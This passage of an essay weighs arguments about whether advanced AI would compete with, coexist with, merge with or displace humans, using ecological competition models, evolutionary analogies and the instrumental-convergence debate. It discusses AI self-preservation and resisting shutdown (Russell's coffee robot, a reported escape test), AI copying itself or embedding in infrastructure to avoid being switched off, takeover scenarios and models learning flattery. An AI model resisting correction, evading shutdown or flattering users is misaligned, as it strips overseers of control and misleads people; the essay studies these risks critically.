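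AI Impacts also points out that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but that doesn't enable it to dominate anyone. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify which abilities matter. Planning, inventing tools and persuading people are much better candidates than arithmetic, and an AI system could be superhuman at some of them and poor at others.

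### Is intelligence a danger to its owner?

Klotz argues that intelligence may be a poor long-term strategy for a species. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because this standard doesn't favour intelligent animals from the start. Cyanobacteria have lasted for billions of years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Klotz also finds no sign that intelligence helped animals survive mass extinctions.

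Klotz then argues that there is an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. A species that can change the world profoundly can also wreck it by accident, so Klotz expects even an AI that shared its makers' goals to pose the same danger.

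The comparison of lifespans is uneven because it compares whole lineages with one species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lived for 450 million years, and the mammal lineage that includes humans is more than 200 million years old. A lineage can lose most of its species and survive through the others, but humanity is a single species and has no such reserve. 马 (2026), in *中外学者发现海洋生物类群灭绝遵循“两阶段”模式*, reports a study of 12 groups of sea animals that illustrates how diversity protects a lineage. In the study's simulations, a group had almost no chance of dying out while its relative diversity stayed above 0.2, even in a disaster on the scale of a mass extinction. Below that threshold, the risk rose exponentially.

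Klotz also says that survivors of all five great extinctions had broadly similar traits, such as small bodies and varied diets. A University of Bristol paper on sea animals, *Extinction vulnerability during ancient biodiversity crises is unpredictable*, casts doubt on this. In its machine-learning model of three mass extinctions, the traits that made animals vulnerable differed from one event to the next.

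Cyanobacteria may be an exception to the paradox. If Kopp and colleagues are right about the ice age, the bacteria endangered themselves without any intelligence.

Klotz thinks the strongest objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. In 2022, for example, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which no other species could do. Klotz answers that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to control them. He accepts that humans' 300,000-year record is too short to settle this.

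Klotz's argument is not reassuring. A lineage can last a very long time and do terrible harm to other species, and the best example is the cyanobacteria at the top of his list. A species or an AI that does not last can also do permanent harm. If humans died out tomorrow, the mammoths would not return, and if an AI took control and later destroyed itself, its end would not help the people it had displaced. Klotz himself concludes that the people who want to build AGI should have to show that its risks are manageable.

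### Competence without intelligence

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that intelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. Evolution selects for competence, which Fix defines as the ability to survive and reproduce, and most competence involves no understanding. A virus takes over a cell's copying machinery without understanding genes, and humans digest food without knowing how. Machines lack this competence because people supply their power and repair their parts. Fix concludes that the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero" unless it has a body that can sustain and copy itself, and doubts that anything but ages of evolution could produce one.

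Fix is right that a clever program can't keep a power station running by thinking alone. But the virus is an awkward example, because viruses can't feed themselves or reproduce without their hosts, yet they can still devastate those hosts. An AI could likewise do serious harm while running on equipment that people maintain. Its dependence on people would not stop it from gaining control over them.

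Engineers have also achieved by design some of what evolution achieved by trial and error, such as flight. Fix used driving as an example of a basic skill that machines struggled to copy, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. A fully self-sustaining industry of machines would be far harder to build, but there is no reason to think it would take a billion years.

### Culture and cooperation

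The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a different account of human power in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans succeed because they learn from one another, so tools and knowledge build up over generations until they exceed anything one person could invent. Large groups accumulate more because they contain more people to make discoveries and to learn from.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in Australia. The local Yandruwandha people lived there on foods that included nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but apparently hadn't learned the whole method of preparing it. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that had taken generations to build up.

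Experiments support part of this account. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution someone had shown them. The demonstrators were human, however, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

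Henrich uses a thought experiment to show why numbers and contacts matter. "Geniuses" have a 10% chance of working out an invention alone, but each has only one friend to learn from. "Butterflies" have a 0.1% chance, but each has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it. If *i* is the chance of inventing it alone, *n* the number of friends and *p* the share of people who have it, the share settles where

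*p* = *i* + (1 − *i*) × [1 − (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance of learning the invention from at least one friend. The table adds a third population that is both inventive and well connected. In all three populations, nobody has the invention at the start, and each generation learns from the one before.

| Population | Chance of inventing alone | Friends | Share who end up with the invention | Generations until over 90% have it |
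| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geniuses | 10% | 1 | 18% | Never |
| Butterflies | 0.1% | 10 | 99.9% | 6 |
| Both inventive and connected | 10% | 10 | 99.9% | 3 |

The well-connected butterflies do far better than the geniuses, even though they are a hundred times less inventive. Making a well-connected population more inventive barely changes the share of people who end up with an invention, but it halves the time taken to reach that share.

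AI Impacts lists culture as an objection to the second species argument, and this objection weakens the premise about superior cognition. If Henrich is right, a brilliant machine without allies or tools might achieve as little as a brilliant human alone in the desert.

AI systems are unusually well placed to benefit from culture. Developers train them on a large part of what humanity has written, whereas chimpanzees can't read. A company can also run many thousands of copies of one model at once. One copy's discoveries don't automatically reach the others, but copies can share notes, and developers can train the next version on the results. AI could therefore become very powerful without any single system being much more intelligent than a person.

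Henrich's account leaves open whether such copies would work together. Human cooperation depends partly on trust, shared rules and the punishment of cheats. Humans also already have a vast network, which AI would have to match, join or take over.

Culture and intelligence are partly compatible explanations for human dominance. Some chimpanzees learn from each other to crack nuts with stones, but they haven't built up anything like human technology. Something about individual human minds, perhaps language or a talent for imitation, must allow people to accumulate knowledge. It would be more accurate to say that humans dominate because their minds allow them to build up knowledge together.

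### Only one case

These explanations are hard to separate because only one living species has human-level intelligence, and humans also have language, skilled hands, fire, long childhoods and an unusual ability to cooperate with strangers. If several intelligent species existed, some without hands and others without large societies, biologists could compare them to see which features gave a species power. Dolphins offer a hint, since they have large brains but no hands and can't make fire, but nobody knows how close they come to human intelligence.

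A single success is also weak evidence about how often intelligence leads to dominance. Even if only one in twenty species with human-level intelligence came to dominate its planet, the first would still have a 5% chance of doing so. Humans are also not a random sample of intelligent species, because only a species that had become dominant would be asking why it had.

Neanderthals may be the closest thing to a second species with human-like intelligence. They had brains about as large as ours, made tools and used fire, but they never became numerous. If their intelligence was close to ours, only one of the two species with that level of intelligence came to dominate. *Homo sapiens* was also fairly rare for most of its history, and began to farm only about 12,000 years ago, with brains much like those of its ancestors.

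## Can a stronger and a weaker species live side by side?

Some people accept that AI may become more powerful than humans but expect the two to coexist. Many weaker species have lived beside stronger ones. Mammals lived beside dinosaurs for well over a hundred million years, and cheetahs live beside lions today. Ecologists have a simple model of when two competing species can both survive.

### The competition equations

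The Lotka–Volterra competition model dates from the 1920s and bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. It follows the numbers of two species that need some of the same things:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × [1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁]

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × [1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂]

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of species 1 and species 2, and *t* is time. The left-hand sides are therefore the speeds at which the two populations grow or shrink.
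- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which each species grows when it is rare and has no competitor.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest number of each species that the area can support on its own.
- *a*₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, and *a*₂₁ is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2. Ecologists call these competition coefficients.

If *a*₁₂ is 2, each member of species 2 holds species 1 back as much as two extra members of species 1 would, according to LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*. If it is ½, two members of species 2 have the same effect as one extra member of species 1.

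Suppose the area could support 1,000 of either species alone, *a*₁₂ is 0.5 and *a*₂₁ is 0.6. The populations stop changing when both square brackets equal zero, which means that

*N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 1,000 and *N*₂ + 0.6*N*₁ = 1,000

Solving these gives about 714 of species 1 and 571 of species 2. Both persist, though each has a smaller population than it would alone.

If *a*₂₁ rises from 0.6 to 1.2, a full population of 1,000 of species 1 limits species 2's growth as much as 1,200 of its own kind would, in an area that can feed only 1,000. Species 2's bracket is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so even a small remaining population shrinks. Species 1 can still grow when it is rare and species 2 is at full strength, because its bracket is still 0.5. Species 2 disappears, and species 1 settles at 1,000.

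Textbooks often say that two species can coexist if each holds itself back more than it holds back the other. LibreTexts warns that this is wrong when the carrying capacities differ. The correct condition is that each species can increase from low numbers while the other is at its full population. In symbols, *a*₁₂ must be less than *K*₁/*K*₂, and *a*₂₁ must be less than *K*₂/*K*₁. The table keeps *a*₁₂ at 0.5 and varies the rest:

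| Effect of species 1 on species 2 (*a*₂₁) | *K*₁ | *K*₂ | Species 1 ends at | Species 2 ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 714 | 571 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 625 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

With a carrying capacity of 1,500, species 2 survives the same competition that wiped it out at 1,000. The bottom row is more worrying because each member of species 1 takes little that species 2 needs, but 10,000 of them together take too much. So the result depends on how far the two species' needs overlap and how large the stronger population can become.

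These conditions don't include the species' growth rates. Faster breeding affects how soon a competitor disappears, but usually not whether it does. Growth rates can affect the outcome when each species holds the other back so strongly that neither can increase from low numbers. In that case, the species with the head start usually wins. Humans have a head start over AI, but developers are releasing AI in many copies at once, and LibreTexts points out that a newcomer can still take over if it arrives in large numbers.

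Real species often depart from the model. In Britain, red squirrels have declined as grey squirrels have spread, and the University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* reports that a virus, squirrelpox, plays a significant role. Greys carry the virus with little harm, but it kills most of the reds that catch it, so greys displace reds partly through disease and not only by competing for food.

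Lions and cheetahs depart from the model in the other direction. LibreTexts' *Interspecific (Two Species) Competition* notes that they eat similar prey and still coexist, although lions sometimes steal cheetahs' kills. Cheetahs manage this partly by avoiding lions. They have their own niche, a way of living that differs enough from their competitors' for them to coexist.

A lion's body restricts it to certain prey and terrain, which leaves room for cheetahs. Humans might also find a niche beside AI, but an AI that could design new machines could move into new kinds of work and new places. The human niche would therefore last only as long as AI had no use for it or chose to leave it alone.

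### What would humans and AI both need?

Humans need food and AI does not, so their needs seem to overlap very little. A rule from ecology explains why that might help them coexist. When several species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can hold its numbers steady on the smallest amount of it should win. If a species dies at rate *d* and gains from the resource at rate *c*, that amount is *R*\* = *d*/*c*. Suppose two species both die at a rate of 0.1, with *c* at 0.02 for one and 0.01 for the other, so their *R*\* values are 5 and 10. The more efficient species keeps multiplying until only 5 units are left, which is too little to sustain the other. Two species that compete for two resources can coexist only if each is better than the other at getting by on one of them.

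This rule may not protect people from AI, even though computers don't eat, because growing wheat takes land, sunlight and water, and generating electricity often takes the same things. Farming already occupies close to half of the world's habitable land. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, whereas solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. An AI could therefore get perhaps twenty times as much energy from a field of solar panels as people get from eating what grows there. Both would also need copper, steel and the factories that process them.

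AI currently competes little with people for resources. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use about 3% by 2030. AI could also run in deserts or in orbit, where hardly anyone lives. But a lion stops hunting when it is full, whereas if instrumental convergence is right, an AI would have a use for more energy whatever its goal. The bottom row of the table would then be the one to worry about, because even a modest overlap in the resources two parties need can be fatal to the weaker one when the stronger one's demand keeps growing.

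The equations also leave out things that matter a great deal for AI. Unlike squirrels, people can make laws and refuse to sell resources. They own the land and the power stations, and they can decide how much land and electricity AI gets, as long as they keep control of those decisions.

### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan-Marquez assumes that the AI's goals differ from ours but still expects it to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because powerful creatures mostly treat others in one of these ways.

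Mutualism is cooperation between species that benefits both. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Mutualism is possible even when one side is far stronger. Humans could do terrible harm to bees but need them to pollinate crops. Brennan-Marquez argues that if bees had worried about humans 12,000 years ago, they would have been right that there was some danger but wrong to give it so much weight.

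Brennan-Marquez also thinks that greater intelligence creates more opportunities to cooperate. People might pay ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could make them the offer. AI can talk to us, so if it wanted rare orchids, it might hire people to pick them instead of building robots to do it.

Bees show that being useful to humans does not always protect a species. Beekeepers look after honeybees in enormous numbers, but the rusty patched bumblebee, also a useful pollinator, has vanished from most of its former range in North America. Pesticides, disease and the loss of wild land probably all contributed, and this could happen without any farmer wanting it. A useful animal can also stop being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had taken over their work. AI would likewise lose its reason to hire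 people if it could build a better orchid picker.

Brennan-Marquez uses jellyfish as an example of avoidance. They sting people, and people could probably kill many of them, but swimming somewhere else is easier. A more capable AI could destroy humans more easily, but it could also avoid them more easily, so Brennan-Marquez sees no reason why greater capability would make it more likely to choose destruction over avoidance.

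The jellyfish example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being able to destroy humanity is enough to make an AI do it. But an AI would have to keep avoiding humans, while it would only have to destroy them once. Humans, unlike jellyfish, could also build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, killing people looks much easier than monitoring them all closely enough to prevent this. The AI would have less reason to kill people if it already controlled every advanced chip factory, because they would then lack the means to challenge it and it could leave them alive at little risk.

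People ignore most species in the sea, including plankton, and Brennan-Marquez concludes from the number of such cases that catastrophe is a rare outcome. But humans and plankton rarely need the same things, so counting pairs like this shows that most species don't conflict and reveals little about what happens to those that do. People wanted to eat the megaherbivores, and most of those species died out. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be destructive, as it has been for many rainforest plants and animals, and that the result for humans would depend on what AI was trying to do.

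Some forms of cooperation would look like farming. Brennan-Marquez accepts this too, but doubts that it would be a catastrophe, and gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend their energy finding food. A pet cat may live better than a wild one, but it doesn't choose where it lives or whether it has kittens. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats whether humans die out and whether they lose power as separate questions, and points out that humans who were spared in a takeover would still be disempowered. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

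### How much does AI depend on people?

Richards and colleagues base their case for coexistence on what AI needs today. They rule out competition for resources, the first of their three routes to extinction, because AI depends on people. They rule out hunting because AI can't physically hunt anyone, though they accept that it could kill huge numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. They rule out climate change because people decide how to power AI, and Richards and colleagues judged in 2023 that its emissions were tiny even compared with those of the rest of computing.

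Some researchers conclude that mutualism is much likelier than competition, because people are as essential to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. But humans have cleared about a third of the world's forests and survived, because they needed only some of the plants. An AI would likewise need only the people who keep it running. The International Energy Agency counted about 67 million energy workers in 2022, less than 1% of humanity. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so an AI would depend on many more people than that, but nobody has shown that it would need all eight billion.

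AI's dependence on people also gives them power only if they can withhold what they provide. A power station worker doesn't deal with AI, and the companies that run it pay for their electricity like other customers. A worker who refused to serve AI would achieve nothing unless many others joined in.

Richards and colleagues agreed that the protection would end if machines ran the whole supply chain. They thought this was a long way off, partly because robotics was progressing far more slowly than AI. They expected that gap to last because robots, unlike software, can't be copied almost instantly.

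Robots have improved a good deal since then. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model yet for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with an earlier baseline, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

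DeepMind also tried the system on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job while another controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. That is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but long jobs need higher reliability. At 96% per step, the robot would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). A robot that detected its mistakes and tried again would do better.

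This progress matters for the 2023 argument because the model that controls a robot is also software. A developer can copy an improved model to every robot able to run it, so robotics can gain some of the speed that Richards and colleagues thought only the digital world had.

They are still right about the rest of the supply chain. Sorting brackets is much simpler than running a copper mine or building a chip factory, and a single machine for printing the most advanced chips has more than 100,000 parts. Motors, batteries and mines can't be copied like software. The November results are a reason to expect the period of dependence to be shorter than it looked in 2023, but we can't tell from them how long it will last.

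### Would people stop in time?

Each step towards an automated economy would, according to Richards and colleagues, be a checkpoint where people could intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this argument out formally:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
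3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people are able to prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Steven Pinker has a shorter version, which is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons systems. To avoid being switched off, it could copy itself to many places or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

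Some of this follows from how Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence. If it greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, it is better at persuasion and hacking. But someone or something would still have to carry out its plan for a copper mine, and if it made money on the markets, it would still have to buy things from somebody. Swoboda and colleagues underrate how long physical construction takes and how visible it is. Their objections to relying on an off switch are more convincing, because people could come to depend on an AI long before it could manage without them.

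They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but preventing a dangerous one would require people to recognise the danger before the system was finished and agree not to finish it. AI models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but wrong explanations. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading developer paused.

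The checkpoints argument shows at most that people could stop, but safety depends on whether they would. A fully automated economy would arrive through many separate decisions, with no single step that everyone could vote on. A mining company would buy driverless trucks because they were cheaper, then a shipping company would automate a port, and each decision would make sense to whoever made it. Likewise, the mammoth hunters never reached a day when one more hunt was obviously a mistake. People today can at least see the trend and set a limit in advance, and the case for doing so is stronger while AI still needs them.

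### Could humans and AI merge?

Two species can also become so dependent on each other that they turn into one organism. About two billion years ago, one microbe came to live inside another, and their descendants are the complex cells of every animal and plant. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could merge in a similar way. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists early signs, including AI's influence on whom people date and which careers are open to them, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In a merged unit, humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

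Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers three ways in which AI could become part of human evolution:

- **Lasting infrastructure.** AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and they change the conditions in which people live and have children.
- **Partnership.** AI systems that copy themselves and vary become tied to humans, as the two microbes became tied to each other.
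- **Inheritance.** Each child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used, so that the human and the AI pass down the generations together.

Only partnership and inheritance would create a combined unit that could itself reproduce and evolve. Rainey thinks companies might become such units too. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI, someone could copy the AI into a new firm, which would then resemble its parent. Competition would favour the firms that were best at producing copies of themselves, and those firms would probably select and keep staff who followed the AI's instructions.

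Humans would have no special position in a merger with AI just because they made it. Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious facial cancer whose cells all descend from those of a single devil, so a lineage that starts inside an animal can go on to harm its species. Even in a successful merger, one partner may end up in charge. In the merger that produced complex cells, the host microbe's line gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes, and Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise describes people as possible components of a unit that AI coordinates.

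As a forecast, this has a problem with timing. Natural selection among combinations of people and AI would take many human generations, each lasting 25 years or more, while AI systems change within months. People could become unable to manage without AI long before evolution merged them with it.

Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. When mitochondria evolved, though, the whole cell gained that stability. By numbers alone, the mitochondrion's ancestor did extremely well, since its descendants live in almost every animal and plant cell. But a human mitochondrion keeps only 37 genes, can't live outside the cell, and relies on the nucleus for nearly all of its proteins. People in that position would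 survive without control over their future.

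## Does it matter that AI is designed and species are not?

Nobody designed gorillas, cats or humans, whereas companies build AI systems on purpose. Many people think this difference is enough to dismiss the comparison between AI and a new species. They may have any of three claims in mind:

- Natural selection gave animals their drives to survive and dominate, so a designed mind need not have them.
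- People decide what AI is for and can correct it when it goes wrong.
- Gorillas did not invent humans, so their fate tells us nothing about what happens to inventors.

These claims can be true or false separately. An AI could lack any survival instinct and still be hard to correct, for example.

### Would a designed mind want to survive?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence alone would not make AI seek domination. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and say that it doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Female Asian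 elephants, they note, are also very intelligent but live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in 2015, writing that people who fear AI project an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses this argument against Russell's gorilla problem. Natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, but two equally intelligent minds can have very different aims, and a mind with no aims might do nothing. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a gene may become more common because it helps its carrier deceive others, but a language model already in use gains no such advantage from deceiving anyone.

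Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence and ambition are separate. But their example of elephants shows only that intelligent animals need not dominate members of their own group. The gorilla problem is about one species' power over another, and people cleared gorillas' forests because they wanted timber and farmland, not because they wanted to dominate gorillas.

The 2019 article also came out before chatbots built on large language models became widespread. These models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive, compete and get their way. A model could therefore pick up something like human drives without evolving them.

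Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have developed a survival instinct. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI systems "want to survive like we do." Hinton was relying on a test in which a chatbot learned that a company was about to shut it down. The test material told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and even explained how it might escape. Following such heavy-handed prompts doesn't show that the chatbot has a survival instinct.

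*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) argues that imitation of human behaviour explains the reported cases of self-preservation in AI systems better than a real drive does. That may be so, but a system that is only imitating a frightened human can still resist being switched off.

### The coffee argument

Instrumental convergence is another answer to Zador and LeCun, and it doesn't depend on human writing. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 listed things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more capable, improving its technology and acquiring resources. An agent might protect itself without valuing its own survival, because it can't finish its task once someone has switched it off.

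*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange about an article by LeCun and Zador. In the exchange, Russell imagines a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the plan with the highest expected reward includes pressing the button. Russell stresses that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

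LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, such as a penalty for harming people. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes, which he said nobody would build.

Invented numbers help show how far these replies work. Suppose that before each delivery there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off for good. The robot's score is the number of cups it delivers, minus any penalty for disabling the person.

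| Task | Expected cups if the robot leaves the person alone | Cups if it disables the person | Penalty needed to remove the incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cup | 0.99 | 1 | More than 0.01 cups |
| One cup a day for 1,000 days | About 99 | 1,000 | More than about 901 cups |

LeCun is right about the single cup, where a tiny penalty is enough. For the long task, the robot gains far more by disabling the person, so the penalty must be about 90,000 times as large. Designers could set an enormous penalty, but it would deter only the actions it covered. A penalty for injuring people would not stop the robot from locking them out of the room. Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, said there were too many such exceptions to list.

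Zador objected that attacking people would be risky because they would retaliate. Suppose people who discovered an attack would destroy the robot before it delivered anything. For the single cup, a retaliation risk of just over 1% would make attacking the worse choice. For the 1,000-day task, the risk would have to exceed about 90%. The threat of retaliation therefore protects people well against a weak robot with a short task, but much less against a powerful one with a long task.

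Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes to avoid. The exchange mixes up two dangers, because Zador is arguing that the robot probably wouldn't kill everyone, while Russell is also worried about people losing control.

*Fetch the Coffee* points out that people worry about a general-purpose agent that works out for itself how to fetch coffee and can foresee what a shutdown would do to its plan. A simple coffee machine doesn't raise this worry because it follows a fixed routine and makes no plans about its off switch.

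### How general is the argument?

Russell's example is about one robot, but instrumental convergence is a claim about nearly all goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result. In a simplified version, an agent's actions can lead to four final situations, three of which it can reach only if it stays switched on. If a goal gives each situation a random value, the most valuable one will be among those three in 75% of cases. If 99 out of 100 situations require staying switched on, the figure is 99%. Staying switched on is therefore the better choice for most goals, because it keeps more options open.

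The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly and to goals picked at random, but developers don't pick goals at random. They try to train systems that accept being switched off, and such systems could be among the exceptions. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, which Turner wrote under the pen name TurnTrout, finds some good points on both sides of the 2019 exchange but warns that the exchange could confuse newcomers.

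Russell's own remedy is to change the design so that a machine is unsure what people want and treats their attempts to stop it as information about that. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this as the "off-switch game". Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the machine off, only a good plan goes ahead. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone.

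The benefit disappears if the machine is certain its plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. Still, the example partly supports LeCun, because it shows that instrumental convergence does not apply to every possible design. Developers may still be unable to reliably train a real system to behave this way.

### Drives that belong to companies

Estep thinks Omohundro and Bostrom imagined the wrong kind of machine, an AI with a single fixed goal. In Estep's view, a current language model serves the goals of millions of users, each only temporarily, so it has no overriding purpose that it would need to survive to achieve.

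Yet the companies that own these models do protect them from interference, make them more capable and acquire electricity and chips for them. Estep calls this "instrumental succession". Humans pursue most of the means on Bostrom's list on the AI's behalf, then delegate more and more of the work to the AI. Control could therefore pass to AI gradually, without the AI seizing it.

Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic adopted before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. These percentages don't show who makes the decisions, since a manager who writes none of a company's code may still control the company. But review gives people control only if they understand what they are reviewing, and Estep expects that understanding to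 become difficult as the models improve.

If Estep is right, the claim about motives is true of today's models but not very reassuring, because a company can pursue its own ambitions with a model that has none.

### Can people choose what AI is for?

Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it." LeCun added in the online exchange that machines should be easier to control than people. Engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while parents and governments can only influence what a person wants, through teaching and laws.

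LeCun gave Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example of a successful correction. It had stopped choosing content simply to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook did change the objective, but only after using the wrong one at that scale.

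Facebook's engineers had at least written down an objective that they could replace, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training. Developers score what the network does and use a method called gradient descent to change the billions of numbers inside it, so that it scores slightly better each time. They can't tell from a high score what the model will do in situations they never tested.

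Training a model therefore involves two processes, which *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates with an AI that plays Pac-Man. An inner program takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while an outer program edits the inner one so that it plays better. The same description can apply to the human brain, with natural selection as the outer process. This comparison differs from one that treats AI as a dangerous new species, because it puts the developers in the place of natural selection and the AI in the place of the humans that natural selection produced.

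### Squirrels, sugar and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, so in a sense it "trained" humans to reproduce. But people don't care above all about having as many descendants as possible. Selection gave them a liking for sex, among other things, and they use contraception to have sex without having children.

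Their online companion to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how this could happen. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels evolved an urge to hide nuts. They didn't need to understand winter or want to spread their genes. Humans evolved a taste for sugar, which used to lead them to nourishing food. Once people could make sweets, that taste led them to eat things that harmed them.

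Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent has the same weakness, because it strengthens whatever produces good scores, whether or not the developers wanted it. They give flattery as an example. People tend to approve of answers that please them, so models that learn from this approval can end up flattering users, including some with delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a much more capable AI could likewise pursue strange goals that happened to accompany good scores during training, and they expect human extinction to follow as a side effect.

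*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premise that evolution failed to align humans. It argues that human intelligence has been a huge success judged by the number of descendants, since there are now eight billion of us. But that success may not last. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women in more than half of all countries were having too few children to replace the population. Contraception hasn't made evolution's "training" fail so far, but it shows that people will act against the training target when they have the means.

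Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that each person's brain learns from its own surroundings, so someone who grew up with contraception has gone through a different "training run" from someone who lived 50,000 years ago. The difference in their behaviour therefore can't show how one trained system would change when people put it to a new use.

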